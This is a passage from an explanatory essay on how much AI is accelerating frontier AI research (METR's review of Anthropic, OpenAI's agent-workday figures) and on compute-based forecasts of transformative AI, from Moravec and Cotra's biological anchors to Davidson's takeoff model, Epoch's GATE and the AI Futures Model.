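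METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to models. According to thezvi, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. That makes the conclusion more credible, since the data evidently changed some minds, but it doesn't let anyone else judge whether the data justified the change.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's published estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose quickly in the second half of 2026. The company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR, which also saw a private version of the report, said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group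 says*.

Later figures come from system cards, the technical documents that Anthropic publishes with its models. According to thezvi, Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.5x or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x in the card for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate, 1.9x, was higher than the Haiku card's because it included newer, unreleased models. The two are therefore successive estimates from much the same data, so their agreement adds little evidence.

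The difference between 1.7x and 2x matters to Anthropic because of a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic reaches the threshold when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra thinks it already has. That isn't quite clear, because METR compared current progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and the fastest sustained rate could be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed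 the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, and said its own models had made the ratings. The index measures who does the work, which is hard to convert into a speed-up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project would take 74% of its former time, a speed-up of 1.35x. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly through this kind of assistance.

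### OpenAI's figures

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. In June 2026, agents were still doing less work than people. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of computation a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000.

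In *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, Kahn (2026) sums this up as agents doing three days' work for each day by a human researcher. But an agent-workday measures effort, and a day of agent effort may be worth much less than a day of a researcher's time. Agents rarely did high-level planning, and a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI says the rise coincided with wider use of Codex, its coding agent, and more available compute. Tadepalli's objection to METR's estimate therefore applies here too.

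Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI's September statement that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself. By the end of November, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman were calling for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up.

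### Why a 12x researcher doesn't mean 12x progress

Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, but METR estimates that overall progress only doubled. Both figures could be right, because a gain in individual productivity shrinks at several stages before it reaches overall progress.

Speeding up one task speeds up a researcher's whole job by less. A researcher who writes code ten times faster but spends half the day on other work finishes the day's work in 55% of the time, a 1.8x gain. Even if the 12x speedup covers the whole job, researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Software is also only one of the two inputs to effective compute, so faster software progress does not make training compute grow faster.

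The last two stages fit in one formula. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by m, software progress depends on labour to the power a, and software normally supplies a share s of the growth in effective compute on a log scale. If research compute and training compute keep to their old trends, the overall pace changes by a factor of

$$P = (1-s) + s\,m^{a}.$$

With m = 12, a = 0.5 and s = 0.5, software progress speeds up by a factor of √12, or about 3.5, and overall progress by a factor of 0.5 + 0.5 × 3.5, or about 2.2.

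Cotra works in the other direction, from a doubling of overall progress to the gain in labour that it would take. Setting P to 2 gives

$$m^{a} = 1 + \frac{1}{s}.$$

If software supplies half to two-thirds of normal growth, software progress has to speed up 2.5x to 3x. Cotra widens this range to 2x to 3x because the size of the acceleration and AI's contribution to it are uncertain. With a = 0.5, the gain in labour is the square of the gain in software progress, so labour has to increase 4x to 9x.

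These figures apply to the start of an acceleration. Researchers who work faster also use up the easier ideas faster, so the boost from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of faster progress, the required boost might be around 10x, though it could be much more or much less.

This is close to the 12x that staff report, but the match only weakly supports either number, because the exponent a = 0.5 is an assumption and the 12x is itself doubtful. If a were 0.25, because experiments depended more on compute, the same 12x would speed up overall progress by only 1.4x.

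### How reliable are the self-reports?

The 12x figure comes largely from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system. According to Infobae, METR considered them very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a gain for one person isn't an equal gain for the company. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

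People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks on their own projects with AI tools and others without. The tasks with AI took 19% longer, although the developers believed the tools were making them faster. The trial used AI tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how useful the models of late 2026 are, but it is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

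Counting output avoids this problem but can overstate the gain in productivity. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as before AI. When code takes less effort to write, people also write code that they wouldn't have bothered with before, so the value of their work rises less than its volume. Thomas Kwa argues in a METR note that, under standard economic assumptions, the 8x figure implies that individual researchers became more than twice as productive. With m = 2 and the other values as before, overall progress would speed up by about 1.2x. Most of METR's estimated doubling would then have to come from something else, or from a further rise in productivity after Kwa published the note in July.

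### Signs of acceleration outside Anthropic

If AI were speeding up research across the industry, the effects should also appear in data that Anthropic doesn't control. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8x in the part of 2026 that the analysis covers.

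Combined revenue can appear to accelerate this strongly even if no single company's growth rate has risen. Todd notes that OpenAI has been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic about 10x. If OpenAI grows 3.5x and Anthropic has a tenth of their combined revenue, the total grows about 4.2x. Once Anthropic has half, the total grows about 6.8x. Todd's test is whether Anthropic can keep growing at its current rate after it makes up most of the total.

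Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), and reads the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat. The article appeared in September, before METR published its findings, and concerns a different company, so it doesn't contradict the finding about Anthropic. But it supports METR's worry that a benchmark index can rise faster than models' ability to do less clearly defined work.

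### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

Even at a doubled pace, the feedback loop may need other inputs to keep going. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research productivity rises 9% with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which means it doubles every 8 points. Their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is 15% per point, or a doubling every 5 points.

Their estimate dates from July, before METR's assessment began. Anthropic's staff have since reported that the latest internal model gives them twice the productivity gain they had reported from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If those reports were accurate, and the two models were less than 5 points apart on the index, the loop would be past the threshold. But the reports come from informal polls, which can't establish that, particularly since research as a whole gains less than each researcher does. METR sees a significant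 risk that progress will accelerate further, but says that the most important contributions to research still come from people working with AI.

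## Forecasting from a compute requirement

Forecasters can use growth rates for compute and software to predict when transformative AI will arrive only if they also know how much effective compute it would take. They can measure the growth rates, but nobody has trained such a system, so they have had to estimate the requirement, usually from the human brain.

### Moravec's brain comparison

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made an influential estimate in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

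$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second}.$$

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that the whole brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He checked this against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue played chess with the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because Moravec had no separate evidence for that fraction.

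The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's target for matching a human brain. But he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person. He thought the date that mattered was when hardware equal to a brain would cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

The forecast date depends heavily on the growth rate. AI programs in 1998 typically had about 500 million instructions per second, 200,000 times less than the requirement, and closing that gap takes between 17 and 18 doublings. Moravec reported that computer capacity had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, the gap would close in 2033, 2024 and 2016 respectively.

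A single H100 chip now performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly ten times Moravec's figure, though it costs far more than $1,000. Its release didn't bring machines with all the abilities of a person. Moravec estimated the speed needed to run an existing brain-like program. He expected manufacturers to train such programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones in the robots, but he didn't estimate how much training the programs would need.

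### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast fills that gap. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, had asked her when human-level AI would arrive, according to Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Her draft report estimates when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She states the compute required for training in FLOP, assuming the algorithms of 2020, and treats later software progress as reducing that requirement.

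Since it isn't obvious what "training" a brain means, Cotra used six interpretations, which she called biological anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives these medians:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | A model with the brain's processing power that gets feedback within minutes | 10³² |
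| Genome | The same processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it performs 10²⁴ FLOP over 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP, so this figure would have put transformative AI almost within reach in 2020. Cotra found that implausible and noted that machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, so she raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP and gave the anchor only 5% of the weight. The evolution anchor, which received 10%, assumes that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time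 and that each computed as much as a nematode worm.

The three neural-network anchors together get 65%. Cotra assumed that a model built with 2020 methods would need ten times the brain's processing power, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second". This is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words. A network of that kind would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and the scaling laws known in 2020 implied that it needed roughly 10¹³ data points. If each data point lasts H subjective seconds, the training compute is

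$$10^{16} \times 10^{13} \times H = 10^{29}\,H.$$

Cotra's full probability distributions centre on a figure about ten times higher.

H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but it may be months for running a research project. The short range for H goes up to 1,000 seconds, the medium range up to a million (about 12 days) and the long range up to a billion (32 years). On a log scale, the middle of the medium range is about nine hours. Cotra considered H the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast.

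She then projected what a developer could afford:

| Input | Assumption | Growth per year | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | Doubles every 2 to 3 years | about 1.3x | Depends on the anchor |
| Chip price-performance | Doubles every 2.5 years | 1.3x | A gain of about a millionfold |
| Spending on one training run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every 2 years | 1.4x | 1% of the largest economy's output |

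These growth rates multiply to about 2.5x a year. The model gives an 8% chance that a transformative model becomes affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She thought other inputs could easily give a median anywhere from 2040 to 2080. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing the work, she warned that many of the inputs weren't "pinned down well".

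### How the forecast aged

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI earlier, to 2040. She gave a 35% chance of it arriving by 2036, up from about 15% in her original report, and 60% by 2050. Her estimates changed because she set a lower threshold for what counts as transformative, now thought training on short-horizon tasks was more likely to be enough, and had seen AI progress faster than she expected.

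Her compute projection has held up well. She took AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, as the most expensive published training run, at about 10²³ FLOP for $1 million, or 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. If chips became four times cheaper by 2025, as she assumed, a run costing $1 billion would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4, the largest known training run of 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

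The software projection was much worse. Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers had optimised directly for a narrow benchmark but could not yet do so for a transformative task. She also wrote that she had spent less time on software than on any other main part of the model. Alexander's February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares her inputs with later figures that John Crox compiled from Epoch AI's data. In those figures, compute had grown 3.6x a year and software efficiency 3.0x, for a combined 10.7x.

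A simplified version of the model, with the medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP and no ceilings, shows how much the assumed growth rates matter. With Cotra's software rate, effective compute in 2025 was 4 × 10²⁶ × 4 = 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020 terms. Growing 2.5x a year, it reaches the anchor around 2044. If software has instead improved 3x a year since 2020, effective compute in 2025 was 10²⁹ FLOP, and it reaches the anchor around 2032 even if compute grows no faster than Cotra expected. If compute also grows at the higher rate, the date is about 2030.

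When Crox put Epoch's figures into a later model by Tom Davidson, which adds feedback from AI to research, the result was also 2030. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the forecast's structure was sound and that one bad input made it wrong. The corrected inputs partly support this, since they give dates close to many present forecasts. But transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody knows whether the compute requirement was right, and the 3x software rate is also uncertain.

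Cotra's uncertainty range should have been wide enough to cover more of the error. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out in 2022 that the model used single values for important rates, including software progress. Using a range for each would have given early dates more probability.

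Cotra now tests her expectations against shorter-term milestones. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, August 2026), she reviewed her January predictions and judged that AI systems were reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She didn't think this should automatically bring forward her dates for more extreme milestones. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI systems.

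### A gap of a million

Suppose transformative AI takes a million times today's effective compute, and training compute keeps growing 5x a year. If software improves 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year and the wait is

$$\frac{\ln 10^6}{\ln 5 + \ln 3} = \frac{13.8}{2.71} \approx 5.1 \text{ years}.$$

With Cotra's software rate of about 1.3x it would be 7.4 years. At 10x, the best guess of Anson Ho at Epoch AI, it would be 3.5 years. The same calculation for smaller and larger gaps gives these waits in years:

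| Effective compute still needed | Software 1.3x a year | Software 3x a year | Software 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ times today's | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 10⁶ times today's | 7.4 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 10⁹ times today's | 11.1 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| 10¹² times today's | 14.8 | 10.2 | 7.1 |

For a million-fold gap in compute, the full range of disagreement about the rate of software progress changes the wait by 3.9 years. If software improves 3x a year, so that the gap shrinks 15x a year overall, an error of three orders of magnitude in either direction in the compute requirement puts the wait anywhere from 2.6 to 7.7 years, a spread of 5.1 years. Errors of that size are easy to make. Cotra's distribution for the requirement covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, and the medians of her anchors alone cover 13. At 15x a year,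 a difference of 13 orders of magnitude changes the wait by 11 years.

Alexander thinks in Astral Codex Ten that the choice of anchor matters much less than this suggests, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. That is a good argument about the median, but it doesn't narrow the range. At Cotra's growth rate of 2.5x a year, each order of magnitude takes about two and a half years, and the short- and long-horizon anchors are 13 years apart. Correcting the software rate in the simplified model moved the date by 12 years, so the choice of anchor and the software rate were about equally important sources of error.

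Later research has also changed the compute requirement. Cotra assumed that the data a model needs grows with its parameter count to the power 0.8. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. That is 600 times Cotra's rough figure, so the compute requirement rises by almost three orders of magnitude. But a reader's comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* suggests that an artificial network might match a brain with far fewer parameters. An animal can take in only so much data in its lifetime, so evolution may have made brains larger than they would need to be with more data.

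Present models give some support to the second view. According to Cotra's August review, a frontier model uses perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If a subjective second covers three or four words, or about five tokens, the model uses roughly 2 × 10¹² FLOP per subjective second, 5,000 times less than the figure used in the neural-network anchors. The anchors set the requirement much too high if models of this size are nearly capable enough to be transformative, but they may still be right if larger models turn out to have some necessary ability that these lack.

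Newer forecasts estimate the compute requirement from AI systems' measured abilities. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that uses time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder". This is an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that time horizons grow as compute to the power 0.454 shows how such a calculation works. Suppose current models can complete tasks that take a person one working day, and the milestone requires tasks that take a working month of 170 hours. The horizon has to grow 21-fold, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of

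$$21^{1/0.454} \approx 800.$$

If the milestone requires tasks that take a working year, the factor is about 190,000. At 15x a year, the waits are 2.5 and 4.5 years. This method avoids guessing how a brain compares with a computer. But the forecaster still has to decide how long the tasks must be, and the exponent comes from models with much shorter horizons.

### Whether AI is waiting for compute

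All these calculations assume that developers could build transformative AI if they had enough effective compute. Moravec defended this assumption with the history of the field. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but the computing power available to AI programs stayed at about a million instructions per second because research budgets fell, more groups shared the money, and cheaper machines replaced faster ones. Once that power began to double every year, programs that read text, recognised speech and steered cars began to work. Epoch AI similarly notes that researchers had proposed many of the methods behind deep learning decades before they had enough compute to make them competitive.

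Rich Sutton generalised this in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). As *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises his essay, AI researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helped for a while, then progress stalled, and the breakthrough came from a general method that could use much more computation. Sutton named two such methods, search and learning. The writer Gwern Branwen describes a strong version of the scaling hypothesis, which goes further and holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, making it bigger is enough.

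Ideas still matter under both arguments. Sutton's lesson is that the methods that last are those that improve with scale, but someone still has to find them. The transformer was one such method, and its advantage over the older LSTM grew with compute. A forecaster in 2015 who estimated the compute requirement for LSTMs would have got a far higher number than for transformers, and could not have predicted the drop from trends in chips or budgets.

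Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, attacked biological anchors in a 2021 essay. He argued that a brain's computation is a very poor guide to what an AI system needs, because the system will work differently and the compute it needs depends on what its designers know. *Bio Anchors*, an archived copy of Alexander's account of the debate, paraphrases another of Yudkowsky's complaints, that people keep producing such estimates and that two years before the end someone will publish one that puts AI 30 years away.

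Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's forecasting method and expected AI sooner than she did. He reasoned that if existing AI techniques wouldn't succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then, and if existing techniques worked sooner, AI would arrive early anyway. Alexander thinks events have supported Yudkowsky's shorter timeline more than his emphasis on new paradigms. By early 2026, the main change in technique since Cotra's forecast was the move to models that reason before answering. Alexander considers this change important but smaller than the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind.

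Cotra's model counts new ideas as part of software progress. A discovery that makes training 1,000 times more efficient brings the date forward by about two and a half years, at growth of 15x a year. The model can't predict when such a discovery will come, and averaging discoveries into a smooth trend hides how irregular they might be. The problem is more serious if existing methods can't produce transformative AI at any scale. The compute requirement is then infinite until someone finds the missing idea, and faster growth in compute brings the date closer only by helping people find it.

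Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, defended a weaker reading of the anchors in his reply to sceptics, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Karnofsky argued that training one enormous model is a crude way to build transformative AI, so the date when this becomes affordable is a rough latest date for its arrival, and better ideas could only make it arrive earlier. Epoch AI similarly calls this date a "soft upper bound". Karnofsky accepted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had found but still thought the method was useful.

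This reply works well against Yudkowsky, who also expected the true date to be earlier, but less well against someone who thinks the crude route won't produce transformative AI. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that large language models won't reach human-level intelligence at any size, because they don't understand the physical world well enough and can't plan properly. He favours systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next. If he is right, developers could pass every anchor except evolution and still not have transformative AI, so the calculated date wouldn't be an upper bound.

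Data could also invalidate the bound. One reader of *Draft report on AI timelines* argues that the framework can handle this, because a forecaster who thinks data is the bottleneck can raise the requirement and replace the software trend with a trend in data collection. That approach needs estimates of how much data is necessary and how fast developers will get it, and nobody has good estimates of either for experience that takes months to produce in the real world.

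### Hardware overhang

If ideas are the bottleneck, compute keeps accumulating while researchers look for them. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg examined the consequences in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). If researchers know how to build human-level AI but lack the hardware, the first system takes up most of a very large computer, and its effects grow gradually as chips get cheaper. If the software arrives last, there is already enough hardware to run many copies of the system, or to run them at much faster than human speed, so the transition is faster and gives less warning. This spare capacity is called a hardware overhang.

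A delay in finding the software for human-level AI would postpone the transition but make it larger, because there would be more chips to run the software on. A comparison like Moravec's shows by how much. If a human-level program needed the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, one H100 at full speed could run one copy, and the AI chips sold up to the end of 2025, equal to about 20 million H100s, could run about 20 million. If someone found the program ten years later, after the stock of chips had doubled every year, the chips could run about 20 billion copies, a thousand times as many.

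Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips used to train a frontier model can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so some overhang arises even if compute is the last missing piece. Shulman and Sandberg's two cases therefore differ in how large the overhang is, since neither starts with a single expensive machine.

The overhang could also be smaller than the calculation implies. In 2010, it was reasonable to expect hardware to improve regardless of progress in AI, because people bought computers for other purposes. AI companies now pay for a large share of the most advanced chips. If language models stopped improving for ten years, investors would probably stop funding data centres long before the missing idea arrived, and many existing chips would wear out. A short delay is more dangerous in this respect, because factories would still be delivering chips already on order. Chips would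 also accumulate if developers paused large training runs but kept building data centres.

### What would tell the two accounts apart

A new capability that appears first in the largest training runs, and only later in smaller ones, suggests that compute was the bottleneck. If it first appears in a run far smaller than the leading developers could already afford, they had enough compute but lacked the method. GPT-5 is hard to classify because it improved on GPT-4.5 with less training compute, which suggests better methods, but the improvement may have depended on OpenAI's growing budget for experiments.

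On the compute-led view, performance on tasks that models fail should improve as models get larger, even if it starts very low. If performance instead stays flat while effective compute grows by several orders of magnitude, and then jumps when someone changes the method, that supports LeCun's view, provided the new method caused the jump. If the developer also bought thousands of examples of the task, the model may only have lacked data.

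So far, most of the evidence favours a moderate version of the compute-led account. Capabilities have improved fairly steadily as developers scaled up transformers, which no alternative has overtaken. But a few ideas, including the transformer itself and reinforcement learning for reasoning, made the extra compute much more useful. The evidence also comes from years when compute grew quickly and researchers had more ideas and more chips to test them on.

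A slowdown in compute growth would be a better test of the simple model. Suppose growth in training compute falls from 5x a year to 1.6x, which is within the range that *Slowdown After 2028* projects, while software keeps improving 3x a year. Each tenfold increase in effective compute then takes about 18 months instead of 10. If capability progress slows by about that much, the simple model is roughly right. If it slows more, software progress depended on growing compute. If it hardly slows at all, better ideas are compensating for the slower compute growth, and it will matter whether people or AI systems are finding them.

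## Forecasting when the inputs depend on one another

Researchers need compute to find better algorithms, better models earn money that pays for more chips, and AI systems now do part of the research. Dividing a gap in effective compute by fixed growth rates ignores these links, so some forecasters simulate the inputs together. Progress tends to accelerate when they include AI's contribution to research, which makes the forecast dates earlier. Making software depend on compute leads to later dates if chips are scarce, because the shortage then slows both inputs at once.

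### Davidson's takeoff model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) put Cotra's estimates of the compute needed for training into a simulated economy. The milestone is AGI (artificial general intelligence), defined as AI that could readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that companies would find the switch profitable and could adapt their work to it within a year. Davidson mainly wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

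The inputs are software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and the dollars spent on the largest training run. They multiply to give effective compute, so their growth rates add. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks in software research, chip research and the wider economy. Faster research improves algorithms and chips, and a larger economy can spend more on training.

Davidson guesses that getting from 20% to 100% takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seems plausible to him. If AI gave no help, effective compute would grow quickly until developers could no longer claim a bigger share of the world's AI chips, then more slowly. Growth would average about half an order of magnitude a year, so the 10,000-fold increase, which is four orders of magnitude, would take 8 years. A more careful simulation of human investment, with extra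 bottlenecks, gives 12 years. Letting AI automate part of the work cuts that to 5. When Davidson varied all the uncertain inputs at once, the median was about 3 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5.

The result depends most on how much compute AGI requires. If it requires less, AGI arrives both sooner and more suddenly. For example, if AGI requires only 100 times the compute of today's largest training run, the remaining gap is at most 100x. Developers would still be using a small share of the world's chips, so they could cross much of that gap just by using more of them.

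Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, compared with 2053 for biological anchors using the same training requirements. The feedback loop explains only part of the ten-year difference, because Davidson also allowed more spending on the largest run and let developers compensate for a weaker AI by running it with enormous amounts of compute. Davidson's model leaves out data and the delays between developing AI and deploying it. Partly to allow for such delays, Davidson's personal range for the time from 20% to 100% was wider than the model's, with a 10% chance that it would take more than 20 years.

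A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's verdict that Davidson, like Cotra, came close on spending and chip price-performance but expected far too little algorithmic progress. Both also ignored growth in the length of training runs.

### Epoch's GATE

*GATE* (2025), a model by Epoch AI, makes investment depend on how much AI can earn. It has three linked parts. The first converts spending on chips and research into effective compute. The second uses effective compute to determine the share of work tasks AI can do and the number of digital workers available to do them. The third calculates economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI. Users can change the assumptions, such as how well AI and human work combine or how costly it is to expand chip production quickly.

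A "social planner" chooses how much to invest each year to maximise the value of everyone's consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much automation each investment will bring. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports that, with the default settings, the planner immediately invests 20% of world output in AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports an optimal investment of $25 trillion for 2025. Actual capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

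Most of this difference comes from how valuable automation is in the model. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and GATE assumes that AI without a body can perfectly replace them in every task. With that much to gain, almost any investment that brings full automation closer is worth making. Real investors don't know whether full automation will come, and much physical work would also need robots. Investment is more moderate in an optional version of the model where investors are uncertain and learn from results.

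Epoch AI's launch announcement for *GATE* described 30% annual economic growth and full automation within decades. Epoch AI advises against reading the results as precise predictions, which seems right, since the model's planner invests more than 20 times as much as real investors do. The model shows why compute growth might not slow when simple extrapolations predict it will. If AI starts to replace a lot of paid work, companies will have the money and a reason to buy more chips. But *GATE* also assumes that an algorithmic improvement gives the same proportional gain at every scale, and that developers always have enough data.

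### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is a group of forecasters known for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. The group has since replaced the forecasting model behind the scenario with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the old model had. This was in significant part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

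The model's main inputs are human researchers, AI coding labour, compute and research taste (the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing). Better AI writes more of the code and makes better research choices. Software then improves faster, which raises effective compute and makes the AI better again. A change to the model in August 2026 slowed this loop slightly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the earlier version let each software improvement take effect at once, whereas a developer has to train a new AI model before benefiting from most of them.

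The first milestone is the Automated Coder from the previous section, an AI worth more to the leading developer than all its human software engineers. The forecasters originally used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this takes, but they couldn't agree on what horizon such a coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August they added revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They also added coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and gave it the most weight.

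A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If u is the present uplift, u* the uplift that the milestone requires and d the doubling time, the wait is

$$d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{u^{*}-1}{u-1}\right).$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put the present uplift at 2x, the doubling time at 5 months and the required uplift at 20x. The doubling time applies to uplift minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the count starts in August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives around May 2028.

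Present uplift is the most troublesome of these numbers. A METR study measured uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported 4x in April. Starting from 1.2x instead of 2x delays the date by a year, to spring 2029. Raising the requirement from 20x to 32x, the full model's median, adds less than four months.

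Kokotajlo found it encouraging that the revenue, uplift and time-horizon methods gave similar dates, because he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results. The authors concede that they might still have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The methods also share most of the model, including the part that converts compute and research into effective compute, so an error in the shared part would move all the dates together.

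### The update of November 2026

Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic surprised the group. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* as a 1.7x acceleration caused by AI. METR's more exact estimate of the total acceleration was 1.9x, and attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7. Taking 80% on a log scale gives nearly the same answer.

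Under the assumptions of the earlier 12x researcher example, an overall acceleration of 1.7x takes nearly six times as much research labour.

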